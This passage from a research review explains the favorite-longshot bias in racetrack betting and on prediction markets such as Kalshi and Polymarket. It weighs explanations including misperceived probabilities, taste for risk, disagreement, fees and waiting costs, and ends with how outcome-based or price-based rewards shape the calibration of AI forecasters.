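On Kalshi, politics has one of the smallest biases in the first column (its coefficient is not statistically different from zero) and the largest in the second. Crypto has the largest bias in the first column but is close to calibrated in most of Le's time periods. Several differences in method could explain these disagreements. Bürgi and colleagues count each recorded price once, leave out hourly markets and include the cheapest and most expensive contracts, which make up most of their sample. Le gives large trades more weight, includes short-lived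 markets and excludes very low and very high prices.

Weather longshots on Polymarket lost a quarter of the stake when contracts were counted equally and gained a quarter when dollars were counted equally. Sports longshots there show no loss under either method, but the interval for the pooled gain of 18.1% runs from −75% to +111%, so it is weak evidence of a reversal. The most consistent finding is the bias in politics, which appears on Intrade, in Le's slopes for both modern exchanges and in both Polymarket averages. These results are not all independent, because Le's Polymarket data overlap with those of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe.

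A claim that the market is biased is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the contracts, the price range, the time before resolution and whether the average gives equal weight to each dollar, contract or event group. The return per dollar measures what bettors as a group earned on longshots. To judge how far to trust a price on an exchange's website, a reader needs the average error per contract in percentage points, since returns exaggerate errors at low prices. Weighting event groups equally is better for testing whether the bias is widespread, because contracts within a group often depend on one result.

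We can't tell from these averages whether a particular price is wrong. A 5-cent contract may be too cheap even in a market where 5-cent contracts are too expensive on average. Prices can also be strongly biased and still forecast well. Political markets have by far the worst calibration in Le's Kalshi data, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.117, while the other five subjects range from 0.007 to 0.022. Yet they have the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports. Political prices distinguish unusually well between events that happen and events that do not, and this outweighs the error added by the compression. Removing the calibration error would improve the political score by only 0.024.

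Training an AI forecaster involves the same choice of weights. If every question counts equally, an election with a separate question for each of 20 candidates has 20 times the influence of an event with one question, as it does in the average over contracts. Training that improves the average over questions could leave the model worse calibrated on events with a single question.

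## Bettors who misjudge probabilities or like risk

Bettors may pay too much for longshots because they overestimate small chances, or because they enjoy risky bets even when they know the chances. They may also disagree with one another, and then the price can differ from their average opinion even when that average is right. Only overestimation is a systematic error in what bettors believe. A taste for risk affects which bets they choose, and disagreement affects how a market combines their bets.

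### Treating small probabilities as larger

Griffith suggested in 1949 that bettors misperceive probabilities, as people did in psychological experiments that found small chances overestimated and large ones underestimated. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, includes a similar idea. It holds that people choosing between gambles replace each probability p with a weight π(p). Snowberg and Wolfers use a formula for this weight from the economist Drazen Prelec:

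π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

When a is 1, the weight equals the probability. When a is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. A value of 0.928 fits the American win bets closely. For a horse with a 1% chance, the calculation is:

- The logarithm of 0.01 is −4.605, so −ln p is 4.605.
- Raising 4.605 to the power 0.928 gives 4.126.
- The weight is exp(−4.126), or about 0.016.

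Bettors therefore value the horse as if it had a 1.6% chance. With no track take, they would accept odds of about 61/1, at which a winning $1 bet returns $62. The horse wins only 1% of the time, so they get back an average of 62 cents per dollar bet. The formula also turns 10% into 11.4%, 50% into 49.1% and 80% into 78.0%. A line through the 1% and 80% points on the logit scale has a recalibration slope of about 1.11, the same as for European soccer odds.

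As Ottaviani and Sørensen note, Prelec's formula switches from overweighting to underweighting probabilities at about 37%, whereas Griffith found the crossover at 16%. Field size can again explain much of the difference. Suppose nine horses have chances of 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2%. The formula gives them weights that add up to about 1.10, but their shares of the pool must add up to 1. Scaling the weights down moves the crossover to about 13%.

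### A taste for risk

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1965 that bettors know the true chances and like risk. In this account, the satisfaction (utility) from winning grows faster than the amount won. If losing has a utility of zero, bettors are indifferent between horses A and B when

p_A · U(O_A) = p_B · U(O_B) = constant

where p is a horse's chance, O is its odds and U(O) is the utility of winning at those odds. Snowberg and Wolfers set the constant to 1, the utility of not betting, so U(O) = 1/p. Bettors will then back the 1% horse at 61/1 if winning has a utility of 100, although it returns only 62 times the stake.

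Jullien and Salanié (2005), in *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors*, describe how Weitzman estimated this utility from 12,000 races in New York. Weitzman sorted the horses into 257 classes by odds and calculated how often each class won. He then found the utility that would make one average bettor, "Mr. Avmart", indifferent between all the classes. The curve bent upward between $5 and $500, which indicates a taste for risk. Mukhtar Ali obtained a similar result in 1977 from 20,247 races.

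Other motives produce the same kind of curve. Bettors may like the small chance of a very large win without liking risk in general, or they may enjoy boasting about having picked a winner at long odds. Snowberg and Wolfers group these motives with risk preference because odds and results cannot distinguish them.

### Why win bets cannot settle the question

Both accounts explain the odds on the 1% horse exactly. A bettor who misjudges the chance as 1.6% values a bet that pays 62 at 0.016 × 62, or about 1. A bettor who likes risk judges the chance correctly but values the payout of 62 at 100, so the bet is worth 0.01 × 100, which is also 1. Both accounts can fit any other odds too, because some probability weight or utility always makes the bet worth 1. Each account has one adjustable curve, and win bets provide only one curve of average returns to fit.

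In the journal version of their paper, Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that comparing the choices bettors have in different races could in principle show whether they misjudge probabilities or like risk. But the studies that tried this had to assume particular mathematical forms for bettors' preferences. Snowberg and Wolfers avoid those assumptions by using a second kind of bet.

### The test with exactas

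An exacta is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. Suppose horse A has a 20% chance of winning, and horse B has a 12.5% chance of finishing second if A wins. The exacta then has a 2.5% chance of paying. Using the weights fitted to win bets, and ignoring the track take, the two accounts give different prices for a contract that pays $1:

- **Misperception.** Bettors judge each step separately. They treat 20% as 21.1% and 12.5% as 13.9%, and multiply the two to get 2.9%. The contract costs 2.9 cents, which corresponds to odds of about 33/1.
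- **Risk preference.** Bettors know that the combined chance is 2.5%, and they pay what they would pay for any bet with that chance. Win bets on 2.5% horses cost 3.5 cents per dollar of payout, so the exacta does too. The odds are about 28/1.

The prices differ because the overpricing is greatest for very small chances. A bettor who judges the steps separately considers only chances of 20% and 12.5%, where the distortion is mild. In general, if E is the odds on the exacta and O_B|A is the odds bettors would accept on B finishing second after A wins, the predictions are:

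Misperception: E + 1 = (O_A + 1) · (O_B|A + 1)

Risk preference: U(E) = U(O_A) · U(O_B|A)

Because the betting data don't include odds on B finishing second, Snowberg and Wolfers estimate them with the Harville formula, which treats the contest for second place as a new race without the winner. If B has a 10% chance of winning and A has a 20% chance, B's chance of finishing second when A wins is 0.10 / (1 − 0.20) = 12.5%.

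They then compared the predictions with actual payouts on exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order). The errors below are average percentage differences between predicted and actual prices.

| Bet | Number of bets | Risk-preference error | Misperception error | Misperception closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% of bets |
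| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% of bets |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% of bets |

Misperception does better for all three bets, but an average error of 28% is still large, and neither account explains the prices well at long odds. The Harville formula could also be wrong. For example, a favorite that fails to win may have been injured, which would make it unlikely to finish second. When Snowberg and Wolfers instead estimated the chances of second place directly from race results, the error for exactas was 33.7% with risk-love and 24.4% with misperception, so the formula doesn't explain misperception's advantage.

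Snowberg and Wolfers also compared exacta and quinella prices for the same two horses. If horses A and B take the first two places, these prices imply a probability that A won, which the misperception and risk-preference accounts calculate differently. Snowberg and Wolfers regressed the order of finish on these probabilities in 60,288 races. Accurate predictions would have a coefficient of 1. The coefficient was 0.63 for misperception and −0.59 for risk preference, so the risk-preference predictions tended to favor the wrong horse.

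In one of their examples, a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse finish first and second. The quinella pays 20/1 on average, and the exacta pays 39/1 if the 4/1 horse won and 44/1 if the 9/1 horse won. Under risk preference, the probability of the order that occurred is U(20) / U(E), where E is the exacta's odds. With a simple risk-loving utility curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to the win bets, this is about 44% if the 4/1 horse won and 37% if the 9/1 horse won. Whichever horse wins, the calculation makes it the less likely winner. The error arises because risk preference implies that bettors overpay heavily for any bet at 39/1, whereas exactas on these two horses are not so overpriced.

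These results favor the specific claim that bettors distort the chance of each step separately, which fits laboratory findings on how people judge multi-stage gambles. If bettors distorted only the combined chance, treating 2.5% as 3.5%, exacta prices would be the same as under risk preference. Snowberg and Wolfers also point out that π(p) could describe a preference. Bettors who know that a horse has a 1% chance but weight it as 1.6% when deciding what to bet would produce the same prices as bettors who believe the chance is 1.6%.

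### Contrary findings

Jullien and Salanié (2000), in *Estimating preferences under risk*, used win bets from 34,443 British races and found little sign of the distortion Griffith described. In most versions of their model, adding probability weights did not explain the bets significantly better than a taste for risk alone, and the estimated weights were close to the true chances of winning.

The fit improved when they allowed bettors to weight the chance of losing separately. They found that bettors gave losing too much weight, mainly when backing favorites. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, estimated the same model on about 176,000 North American races and found the same pattern. They estimate that bettors treat a 50% chance of losing as about 82%, which makes favorites unattractive and leaves them underpriced. Bettors in this model still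 misjudge probabilities, but they misjudge the chance of losing with a favorite more than the chance of winning with a longshot. As Jullien and Salanié acknowledge in their survey, the data fit equally well if bettors get more enjoyment from backing unlikely winners.

A 2007 study of win bets by Amit Gandhi favored risk preference over misjudged probabilities as the explanation. *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences* (2019), which Gandhi wrote with Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues, points instead to how bettors weight probabilities. It analyzed more than 25,000 American races and allowed bettors' tastes to differ. Models in which bettors used the true probabilities without reweighting them fit very poorly, even when attitudes to risk varied. Most of the improvement in fit came from letting bettors weight probabilities nonlinearly.

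The risk-preference explanation also requires almost everyone at the track to like risk. A risk-averse bettor would never back a longshot, because favorites are likelier to win and in practice also offer a better return on average. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial estimated a model in which bettors' attitudes to risk vary, and found that 98.8% of bettors were risk-loving.

Their own explanation is that bettors disagree. In the model they prefer, about 70% of bettors have nearly correct beliefs and the rest have widely scattered ones. Suppose a longshot has a 0.9% chance of winning against a single opponent, and 100 bettors stake $1 each. Ninety-nine know the true chance and back the favorite, while one thinks the longshot's chance is above 1% and backs it. That bettor's $1 is 1% of the pool, so a bet on the longshot loses 10% on average before the track take. A few mistaken bettors can therefore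 cause a large bias in returns even when most bettors judge the race correctly.

The disagreement model fitted the races slightly better than the model with separate weights for winning and losing, and a specification test rejected only the latter. Maiden races, which are for horses that have never won, provide stronger evidence. Bettors know less about these horses, and the favorite-longshot bias is much stronger in these races, even among horses of similar value. A fixed taste for risk or a fixed weighting curve would produce the same bias in both kinds of race. Disagreement should produce a stronger bias in maiden races, because beliefs are likely to be more scattered when information is scarce.

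Neither set of findings refutes the other. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial's estimates come from win bets. Snowberg and Wolfers argue that models of disagreement predict the same exacta prices as models of risk preference if bettors judge the combined chance. If bettors judged each step separately, disagreement could also fit the exacta prices. The exacta test is good evidence against a pure taste for risk, but it doesn't show that the typical bettor overestimates longshots.

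### How disagreement affects a price

Ali showed in 1977 why a pool understates a favorite's chance when bettors disagree. Consider a race between two horses with no track take. Each bettor has the same amount of money and stakes all of it on the horse that looks underpriced. If the favorite's share of the pool is m, the bettors who back it are those who think its chance is above m. The price therefore settles where

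share of bettors with beliefs above m = m

Suppose beliefs about the favorite are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, so both the median and the mean are 70%. The condition becomes (0.90 − m) / 0.40 = m, which gives m = 0.643. At that price, 64.3% of bettors think the favorite's chance is higher and back it.

A price of 70% would not last, because only half the bettors would then back the favorite, which would lower its share of the pool to 50%. More generally, if the favorite's share is above one half, more than half of the bettors believe its chance exceeds the price, so the median belief is above the price. By the same argument, the median belief about the longshot is below its price. If the median bettor is right, as Ali assumed, the result is a favorite-longshot bias.

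The gap depends on how much bettors disagree. If beliefs range only from 65% to 75%, the price is 68.2%. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) extends this result to traders who also learn from the price. It finds that the price responds too little to new information, and that the shortfall grows as traders' initial beliefs differ more.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, derives Ali's condition for an exchange. A contract that costs 70 cents requires 70 cents from the Yes buyer and 30 cents from the No buyer. If everyone stakes the same amount, the market balances only when 70% of traders buy Yes, so the price is not an average of their beliefs. The price stays the same even if traders see it and move their beliefs toward it, as long as no one changes sides.

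Manski then asks what a price p shows about the mean belief. A fraction p of traders must have beliefs above p, and the rest must have beliefs below it. This puts limits on the mean:

- The mean is lowest when the Yes buyers believe the chance is barely above p and everyone else believes it is zero. It is then close to p · p = p².
- The mean is highest when the Yes buyers are certain the event will happen and everyone else believes the chance is barely below p. It is then close to p + (1 − p) · p = 2p − p².

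A price of 70 cents is therefore compatible with a mean belief anywhere from 49% to 91%, and a price of 5 cents with one from 0.25% to 9.75%. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its traders' mean belief could still be an accurate 3%. The mean belief reaches these limits only if traders disagree extremely, and the range does not imply a bias in either direction, because the price is its midpoint.

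Both results assume that traders stake everything they have on any difference between their belief and the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, examine more cautious traders, whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth y who believes the chance is q buys

x = y · (q − p) / (p · (1 − p))

contracts at price p, where a negative number means selling. Suppose two traders have $100 each and believe the chance is 60% and 80%. At 70 cents, one wants to sell 47.6 contracts and the other wants to buy 47.6, so the market balances at their mean belief. With more traders, purchases and sales balance when the sum of y · (q − p) is zero, which makes the price the mean belief weighted by wealth. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that, for traders who share the same utility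 function, price and mean belief always coincide only if that function is logarithmic.

Traders who are less cautious than this push prices toward 50%, as in Ali's pool. More cautious traders push them toward 0% or 100%, which would produce a reverse favorite-longshot bias if the mean belief is accurate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that price and mean belief usually differ by no more than one percentage point when beliefs span ten points, although the difference is larger for traders who stake everything. A one-point difference is too small to explain the compression in political prices on Kalshi, but it could still matter for returns on longshots.

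## Private information, trading costs and market rules

A price can stay wrong even when some bettors know the true chance, because correcting it may not be profitable. Bookmakers' pricing, trading fees and the wait for a payout can also move prices away from the true chances. All of this can happen even if bettors as a group don't overestimate longshots.

### Informed bettors at the racetrack

In a betting pool, every extra dollar on a horse lowers its payout, so a large bettor who knows the true chance has a reason to stop early. Rufus Isaacs analyzed this problem in 1953. In their survey, Ottaviani and Sørensen illustrate it with a two-horse race and no track take. Other people have staked $50 on each horse, and one bettor knows that horse A has a 75% chance. If this bettor stakes b dollars on A, the expected profit is

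b · (0.75 · (100 + b) / (50 + b) − 1)

| Stake on A | A's share of the pool | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50.5% | $0.49 |
| $36.60 | 63.4% | $6.70 |
| $50 | 66.7% | $6.25 |
| $100 | 75% | $0 |

Profit is highest with a stake of $36.60, which leaves A priced at 63.4%. Moving the price to 75% would take a $100 stake and earn nothing, because the lower payout applies to the whole stake. A forecaster scored with the Brier or log score has no such reason to report a probability lower than the one it believes.

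If many informed bettors compete, each has little effect on the odds, and together they push the price to 75%. William Hurley and Lawrence McDonough showed in 1995 that a track take stops them sooner. With a take of 17%, a dollar bet on A returns 0.83 × 0.75 / m on average, where m is A's share of the pool. Informed bettors stop when m reaches 62.3%, where the bet breaks even. At that price, a dollar bet on the longshot returns 55 cents on average. Informed bettors can't profit by selling the longshot, because a pool doesn't accept negative bets.

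By the same calculation, backing the longshot pays only if A's share is above 79.3%. Informed bettors therefore do not bet when A's share is between 62.3% and 79.3%. This range extends 13 points below A's true chance of winning but only 4 points above it, so large errors can survive only in the direction of the favorite-longshot bias.

The track's take is a better explanation for why a bias persists than for why it starts. Hurley and McDonough assume that uninformed bettors bet at random, which makes the horses' shares of the pool more equal. If informed bettors then backed the favorite in most races until doing so was no longer profitable, favorites would break even after the take. In the American data, backing the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, so on average informed bettors had no reason to bet on them.

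Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, offer an explanation in which every bettor is rational. Much of the money is bet just before the race, so bettors can't see each other's final bets. Suppose two horses look equally good beforehand, and each of ten bettors has independent private information that points to the winner 75% of the time. Six back A and four back B, so A's price is 60%. Each bet on A triples the odds that A will win, and each bet on B divides them by three. A has two more bets than B, so the odds are 9 to 1 in its favor, a 90% chance of winning.

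Each bettor used the available information correctly, but nobody knew about the six-to-four split before betting. If bettors could revise their bets at the final odds, they would move money to A and the bias would disappear. The gap between A's price and its chance of winning grows with the number of bettors. With 100 bettors split 55 to 45, A's price is 55% but A is almost certain to win. Real races are less extreme because bettors share much of their information and luck affects the result. With very few bettors, the bias can reverse. If only two people bet and both choose A, its price is 100% but its chance of winning is 90%.

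A 1982 study by Peter Asch, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt supports part of this account. It found that late changes in the odds help predict the winner, as they should if informed people bet late. The absence of the bias in Hong Kong is harder to explain this way, since bettors there stake far more on each race. The account also applies mainly to pools, because customers of bookmakers and exchanges know their price when they bet.

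### Bookmakers' defenses

A bookmaker loses money to customers who know more. An insider's winning $1 bet costs $9 at odds of 9/1 but only 25 cents at 1/4, which is a reason to offer poorer odds on longshots. Hyun Song Shin built a model of this problem in 1991, with a single bookmaker and insiders who always know the winner. The other customers' beliefs range evenly from 0% to 100%. In the version that Ottaviani and Sørensen present, the most profitable price for a bet that pays $1 is

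m = √(q / (1 − z))

where q is the true chance and z is the insiders' share of bettors' wealth. The average return per dollar is q / m, or √(q · (1 − z)). If z is 2%, bettors get back 89 cents per dollar on an 80% favorite and 44 cents on a 20% longshot.

Without insiders, the same formula gives 89 and 45 cents. Almost all the bias in this version therefore comes from the bookmaker's monopoly, and the bias disappears if bookmakers compete. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that the bias can return under competition when insiders are only partly informed. The soccer evidence also fits pricing power better than fear of insiders, because the bias is absent in Asian handicap betting, where bookmakers accept well-informed customers.

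In *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, Whelan (2023) questions the monopoly assumption because online bookmakers have many competitors. Whelan instead assumes that competing bookmakers know the true chances but dislike risk, and that their customers are right on average but disagree with one another.

Suppose a favorite has an 80% chance of winning, and bookmakers need 5% of stakes for costs and profit. Decimal odds of 1.19 on the favorite and 4.75 on the longshot would give both bets an expected loss of 5%. Customers' estimates of the favorite's chance are spread evenly from 75% to 85%. At these odds, only those with estimates above 84.2% back the favorite, and only those with estimates below 78.9% back the longshot. Out of 100 potential customers, 8 back the favorite, 39 back the longshot and the rest don't bet.

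If each customer stakes $1, the bookmaker gains about $38 when the favorite wins and loses about $140 when the longshot wins. The bookmaker can remove this risk by raising the favorite's odds to about 1.23 and lowering the longshot's to about 4.18, so that the total payout is the same either way, as in a betting pool. Bettors then lose an average of 1.6% on the favorite and 16.4% on the longshot, similar to the losses in the tennis data.

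Whelan calculates that bookmakers with ordinary levels of risk aversion would set odds close to these, and argues that taking bets on many matches would not change the result. That argument is doubtful for a large firm, because the standard deviation of the average profit rate over 100 similar, independent matches is a tenth of that for one match. A bookmaker would have to be very cautious to price each match as if it were the only one.

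### Fees and waiting on exchanges

Exchange traders can bet against a longshot by buying No, but they pay fees, which take a larger share of a small stake. Suppose an exchange charges 1 cent per contract and prices equal the true chances. A 5-cent contract costs 6 cents with the fee and returns 5 cents on average, a loss of 17%. A 95-cent contract costs 96 cents and returns 95 cents on average, a loss of 1%. Returns after fees then show a favorite-longshot pattern even though the prices are correct.

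Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, finds that the most common types of fee push longshot prices slightly below the true chance, the opposite of the usual bias. Fees make longshots relatively riskier, which reduces demand for them. Under Kalshi's former fee formula, the cheapest contracts would trade about 3% below their true value, and their buyers would lose less than 4% after fees. Actual buyers of Kalshi contracts at 10 cents or less lost more than 60%, so fees explain little of the loss. Fees also keep out traders whose beliefs are close to the price, and in Whelan's model these traders have the most accurate beliefs.

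Waiting has a cost too, because a trader can't use the money until the contract resolves. Page and Clemen show how this moves prices toward 50%. Suppose traders will give up $1 today only for an expected $1.10 at resolution, and Yes costs 90 cents:

- A Yes buyer needs an expected payout of 0.90 × 1.10 = 99 cents, and so must believe the chance is above 99%.
- A No buyer pays 10 cents and needs an expected 11 cents, and so must believe the chance of Yes is below 89%.

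Anyone who puts the probability between 89% and 99% stays out. That range extends nine points above the 90-cent price but only one point below it, so this usually excludes more buyers of Yes than buyers of No, and the price falls. At 10 cents, it usually excludes more buyers of No, and the price rises. The effect grows with the waiting time, as the bias did on Intrade.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No shares cost about 96 cents. Buyers stood to gain about 4.2%, but only by leaving their money in place for most of the year. A Yes price near 4 cents therefore doesn't show that traders put the chance at 4%.

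Gebele and Matthes measured the discount using contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days in a row. Near-certain contracts look more underpriced the further they are from resolution, and correcting for the discount removed 48–88% of that pattern. But Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which excludes some contracts that looked almost certain and then lost. Part of the estimated discount may therefore be compensation for the risk of being wrong.

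Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest. Kalshi pays it on traders' collateral, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on selected long-dated positions. The cost is small over short periods anyway. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) makes this point about positions held for four days. At 10% a year, holding a 95-cent contract for ten days costs about a quarter of a cent. Kalshi's price coefficient was 0.036 on the closing day and 0.038 ten days earlier, so discounting can't be the main cause there.

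### A model of makers and takers

Bürgi and colleagues explain Kalshi's returns with a model in which traders choose between making and taking. The inflation market from April 2025 shows how the choice works. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents plus a fee of 1.5 cents, while a maker could offer 28 cents and pay no fee. Suppose makers find a match 60% of the time, the rate that Bürgi and colleagues assume:

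| Trader's belief | Expected gain from taking | Expected gain from making | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 − 33.5 = 6.5 cents | 0.6 × (40 − 28) = 7.2 cents | Make |
| 45% | 45 − 33.5 = 11.5 cents | 0.6 × (45 − 28) = 10.2 cents | Take |

The choice changes at a belief of about 42%. Takers hold more extreme beliefs than makers and pay more for the same contract, so they do worse.

Disagreement and fees alone don't reproduce the data. If beliefs are right on average, makers in the model profit from takers' mistakes at every price, and they profit most on cheap contracts. Actual makers lost money on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues therefore let the average belief lean toward 50%:

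average belief = true chance + β · (50% − true chance)

The best-fitting values of β lie between 0.06 and 0.12. With β set to 0.09 and individual beliefs varying around the average by a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, the model reproduces the returns of both makers and takers well across the whole price range.

Bürgi and colleagues describe the required bias as modest. When the true chance is 15%, the average belief is about 18%. When the true chance is 5%, the average belief is about 9%, which is four points too high but almost double the true chance.

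The finding that traders must overestimate small chances also depends on assuming that their beliefs are equally spread out for every event. When the true chance is 5%, about a fifth of traders in the model would put the chance below zero. The same assumption leads the model to predict that makers profit most on cheap contracts when beliefs are right on average. If people disagree less about very unlikely events, the model might need a different amount of overestimation to fit the data. The other parameters are even less certain, because a higher matching rate and wider disagreement affect the fit in similar ways.

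### Why traders don't remove the bias

If a 5-cent contract wins only 2% of the time, a trader can buy the other side for 95 cents and win 98% of the time. The average gain is 3 cents, a little over 3% of the stake before fees. Kalshi's taker fee of a third of a cent would reduce the gain to about 2.8%.

A gain of that size within a few days is large compared with the return on most investments, and the trader could reinvest it. But one loss costs 95 cents, as much as 19 wins earn. The trader needs about 87 independent contracts for the expected total profit to be twice its standard deviation. The trader must also know that such contracts win 98% of the time rather than 95%, and a small sample can't establish that.

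Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why traders have not removed the bias on Kalshi:

- **Small markets.** Even the most heavily traded tenth of contracts averaged only about $526,000 in total bets. In the inflation market, just $33.60 of Yes was available at the best price. A trader with much more money to invest would have to accept worse prices.
- **Risk.** Makers who paid at least 50 cents earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%.
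- **Lack of information.** Traders may not have known about the bias on Kalshi before anyone had documented it.

The last reason is the least convincing, because the same bias has been public knowledge in horse racing since 1949. Spreading money over many unrelated contracts would reduce the risk, but small markets limit how much a trader could earn for that effort.

### Tests on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested several of these explanations by comparing purchases at less than 10 cents under different trading conditions. The returns below exclude fees, so the fee comparison tests whether fees discourage traders from selling overpriced longshots.

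| Condition | Longshot return, equal contracts | Longshot return, equal dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer was the maker | −3.5% | −17.6% |
| Buyer was the taker | −31.2% | −22.2% |
| No reported fee | −5.2% | −20.8% |
| Reported fee | −13.0% | +10.0% |
| Separate collateral | −5.9% | −9.8% |
| Shared collateral | −7.8% | −25.8% |

Longshots lost money even in markets without reported fees, so fees are not required for the losses. Losses were larger where fees applied under only one of the two averages, and under the equal-dollar average the intervals for both fee groups include zero. Takers did worse than makers under both averages, as the Kalshi model predicts, but makers also lost money.

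Makers might lose because someone accepts their offer to buy after bad news has made it too generous. If so, prices should fall soon after the purchase. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed one set of longshot purchases by makers and found that prices were 4.9% higher after five minutes and 6.6% higher after a day, although the purchases lost 36.3% by resolution. These results show no early fall, but makers may still have made some of the purchases at outdated prices.

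The collateral comparison tests whether a shortage of cash keeps traders from selling longshots. In an election with three candidates, it normally takes $3 to create a Yes and a No contract for each one. With shared collateral, $1 is enough to create a Yes contract for each candidate, because only one can win. Losses on longshots were larger where traders could share collateral, though they should have been smaller if cash were the obstacle.

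This result seems to conflict with Gebele and Matthes, who find that a similar arrangement reduces the discount on near-certain contracts, but the two studies measure different things. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compare different events without adjusting for the time to resolution, and events with shared collateral may differ in other ways. Their result is evidence against cash being the main cause of longshot losses, but it doesn't show that sharing collateral has no benefit.

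More experienced accounts generally lost less on longshots, but they still lost money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted accounts into five experience groups by past spending, months of activity, number of markets and time since first trade. With equal dollars, longshot returns were −38%, −44%, −24%, −22% and −22% from the least to the most experienced group, and all five intervals exclude zero. The most experienced accounts did only 0.83 percentage points better than the average for purchases in the same market and week at nearly the same price. Most of their advantage over beginners therefore came from trading in different markets, at different times or at different prices.

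Longshots also lost the most, 28.7%, in the quarter with the most previous trading, compared with between 4% and 7% in the other three. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that this fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's prediction of a stronger bias when more informed people bet. But that prediction is about betting pools, and on Kalshi the bias was strongest in the least traded contracts.

The Polymarket data don't show what sellers knew, so longshot buyers may have lost to better-informed traders. The losses could also come from disagreement, if the people who buy each longshot are the ones who overrate it most. Those people could change from one market to the next, which would explain why accounts that repeatedly bought longshots lost 22%, only slightly more than the 20% that other accounts lost.

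## What the reward asks for: outcomes, prices, profit or rank

Bettors' preferences, beliefs and trading costs can each make betting prices wrong. Which of these causes can affect a trained forecaster depends largely on its reward, so it matters which forecast gets the highest average reward. Below, p is the true chance of an event, q is the model's forecast and m is the market price.

### Outcomes

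Under the Brier score, a forecast of q loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The expected loss is

p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = (q − p)² + p · (1 − p)

The forecast cannot change the last term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The first term is zero only when q = p. If the true chance is 60%, for example, the unavoidable loss is 0.24, and a forecast of 70% adds 0.01. The log score has the same best forecast, but the added cost of an error is

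p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here p is the share of yes outcomes among all questions the model can't tell apart. A model with better information can tell more questions apart, so its best forecasts differ from those of a model with worse information.

A bettor's taste for risk doesn't enter this calculation, because training averages the scores directly and doesn't convert them into utility. If it did, it would cause the opposite error. Risk-loving bettors overprice longshots because longshots offer the largest payouts, whereas a risk-loving forecaster would understate the chances of longshots because more extreme probabilities make its score riskier. Suppose a forecaster earned one minus the Brier loss and, as a risk-lover might, maximized the expected square of that reward. Its best forecast for an event with probability p would be 3p − 1, within the limits of 0 and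 1, so it would state 80% for a 60% event and 20% for a 40% event.

Fees, waiting costs and the fear of better-informed traders also don't bias a model trained on resolved outcomes. But the model can start training with distorted beliefs about small chances, which the reward then has to correct.

### Market prices as labels

Developers can also score a forecast q against the market price m at the time of the question. The loss is then (q − m)², and the best forecast is the average price of contracts that look the same to the model. Outcomes don't enter the calculation, so the model learns any bias in the prices.

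Le's estimated slope for political contracts on Kalshi about a week before resolution implies that a 70-cent contract has a true chance of about 83%, if the intercept is zero.

| Training | Best forecast | Expected Brier loss on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Price is the label | 70% | 0.158 |
| Outcome is the label, and the model sees the price | 83% | 0.141 |

Training a model to match prices is therefore harmful, but prices are still useful as an input. A model given prices and trained on outcomes can learn that political favorites win more often than their prices imply. It would need a separate correction for each subject. When Le fitted calibration curves without assuming a logistic shape, political contracts at 75 cents won 88.6% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price won 69.1%.

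*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, a 2025 position paper by Lee, Yang and colleagues, warns that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. Such a model could still beat individual prices whose errors are random, because it learns the average price of similar contracts and the errors cancel out, but it can't remove an error that all those contracts share.

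The attraction of prices is that they contain much less noise than outcomes. A single outcome is always 0 or 1, far from an 83% chance, whereas the 70-cent price is off by only 13 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that prices are the better label when few similar questions exist and outcomes are better when many do. The expected squared error of an average of N independent outcomes is p · (1 − p) / N, so the number at which outcomes become better depends on the size of the bias:

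- For the political contract, the squared error of the price is 0.13² = 0.0169, and the average outcome has a smaller error from nine similar questions onward.
- For a 5-cent contract with a 3% chance, the squared error of the price is only 0.0004, and it takes about 73 similar questions.

As the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* puts it, the two sources of reward "trade variance for bias".

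A reward that mixes outcomes with market prices keeps part of the market's bias. Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes while penalizing forecasts that differ from the price. If both parts are squared errors with equal weight, the forecast with the highest expected reward for the political contract is 76.5%, halfway between the price and the true chance.

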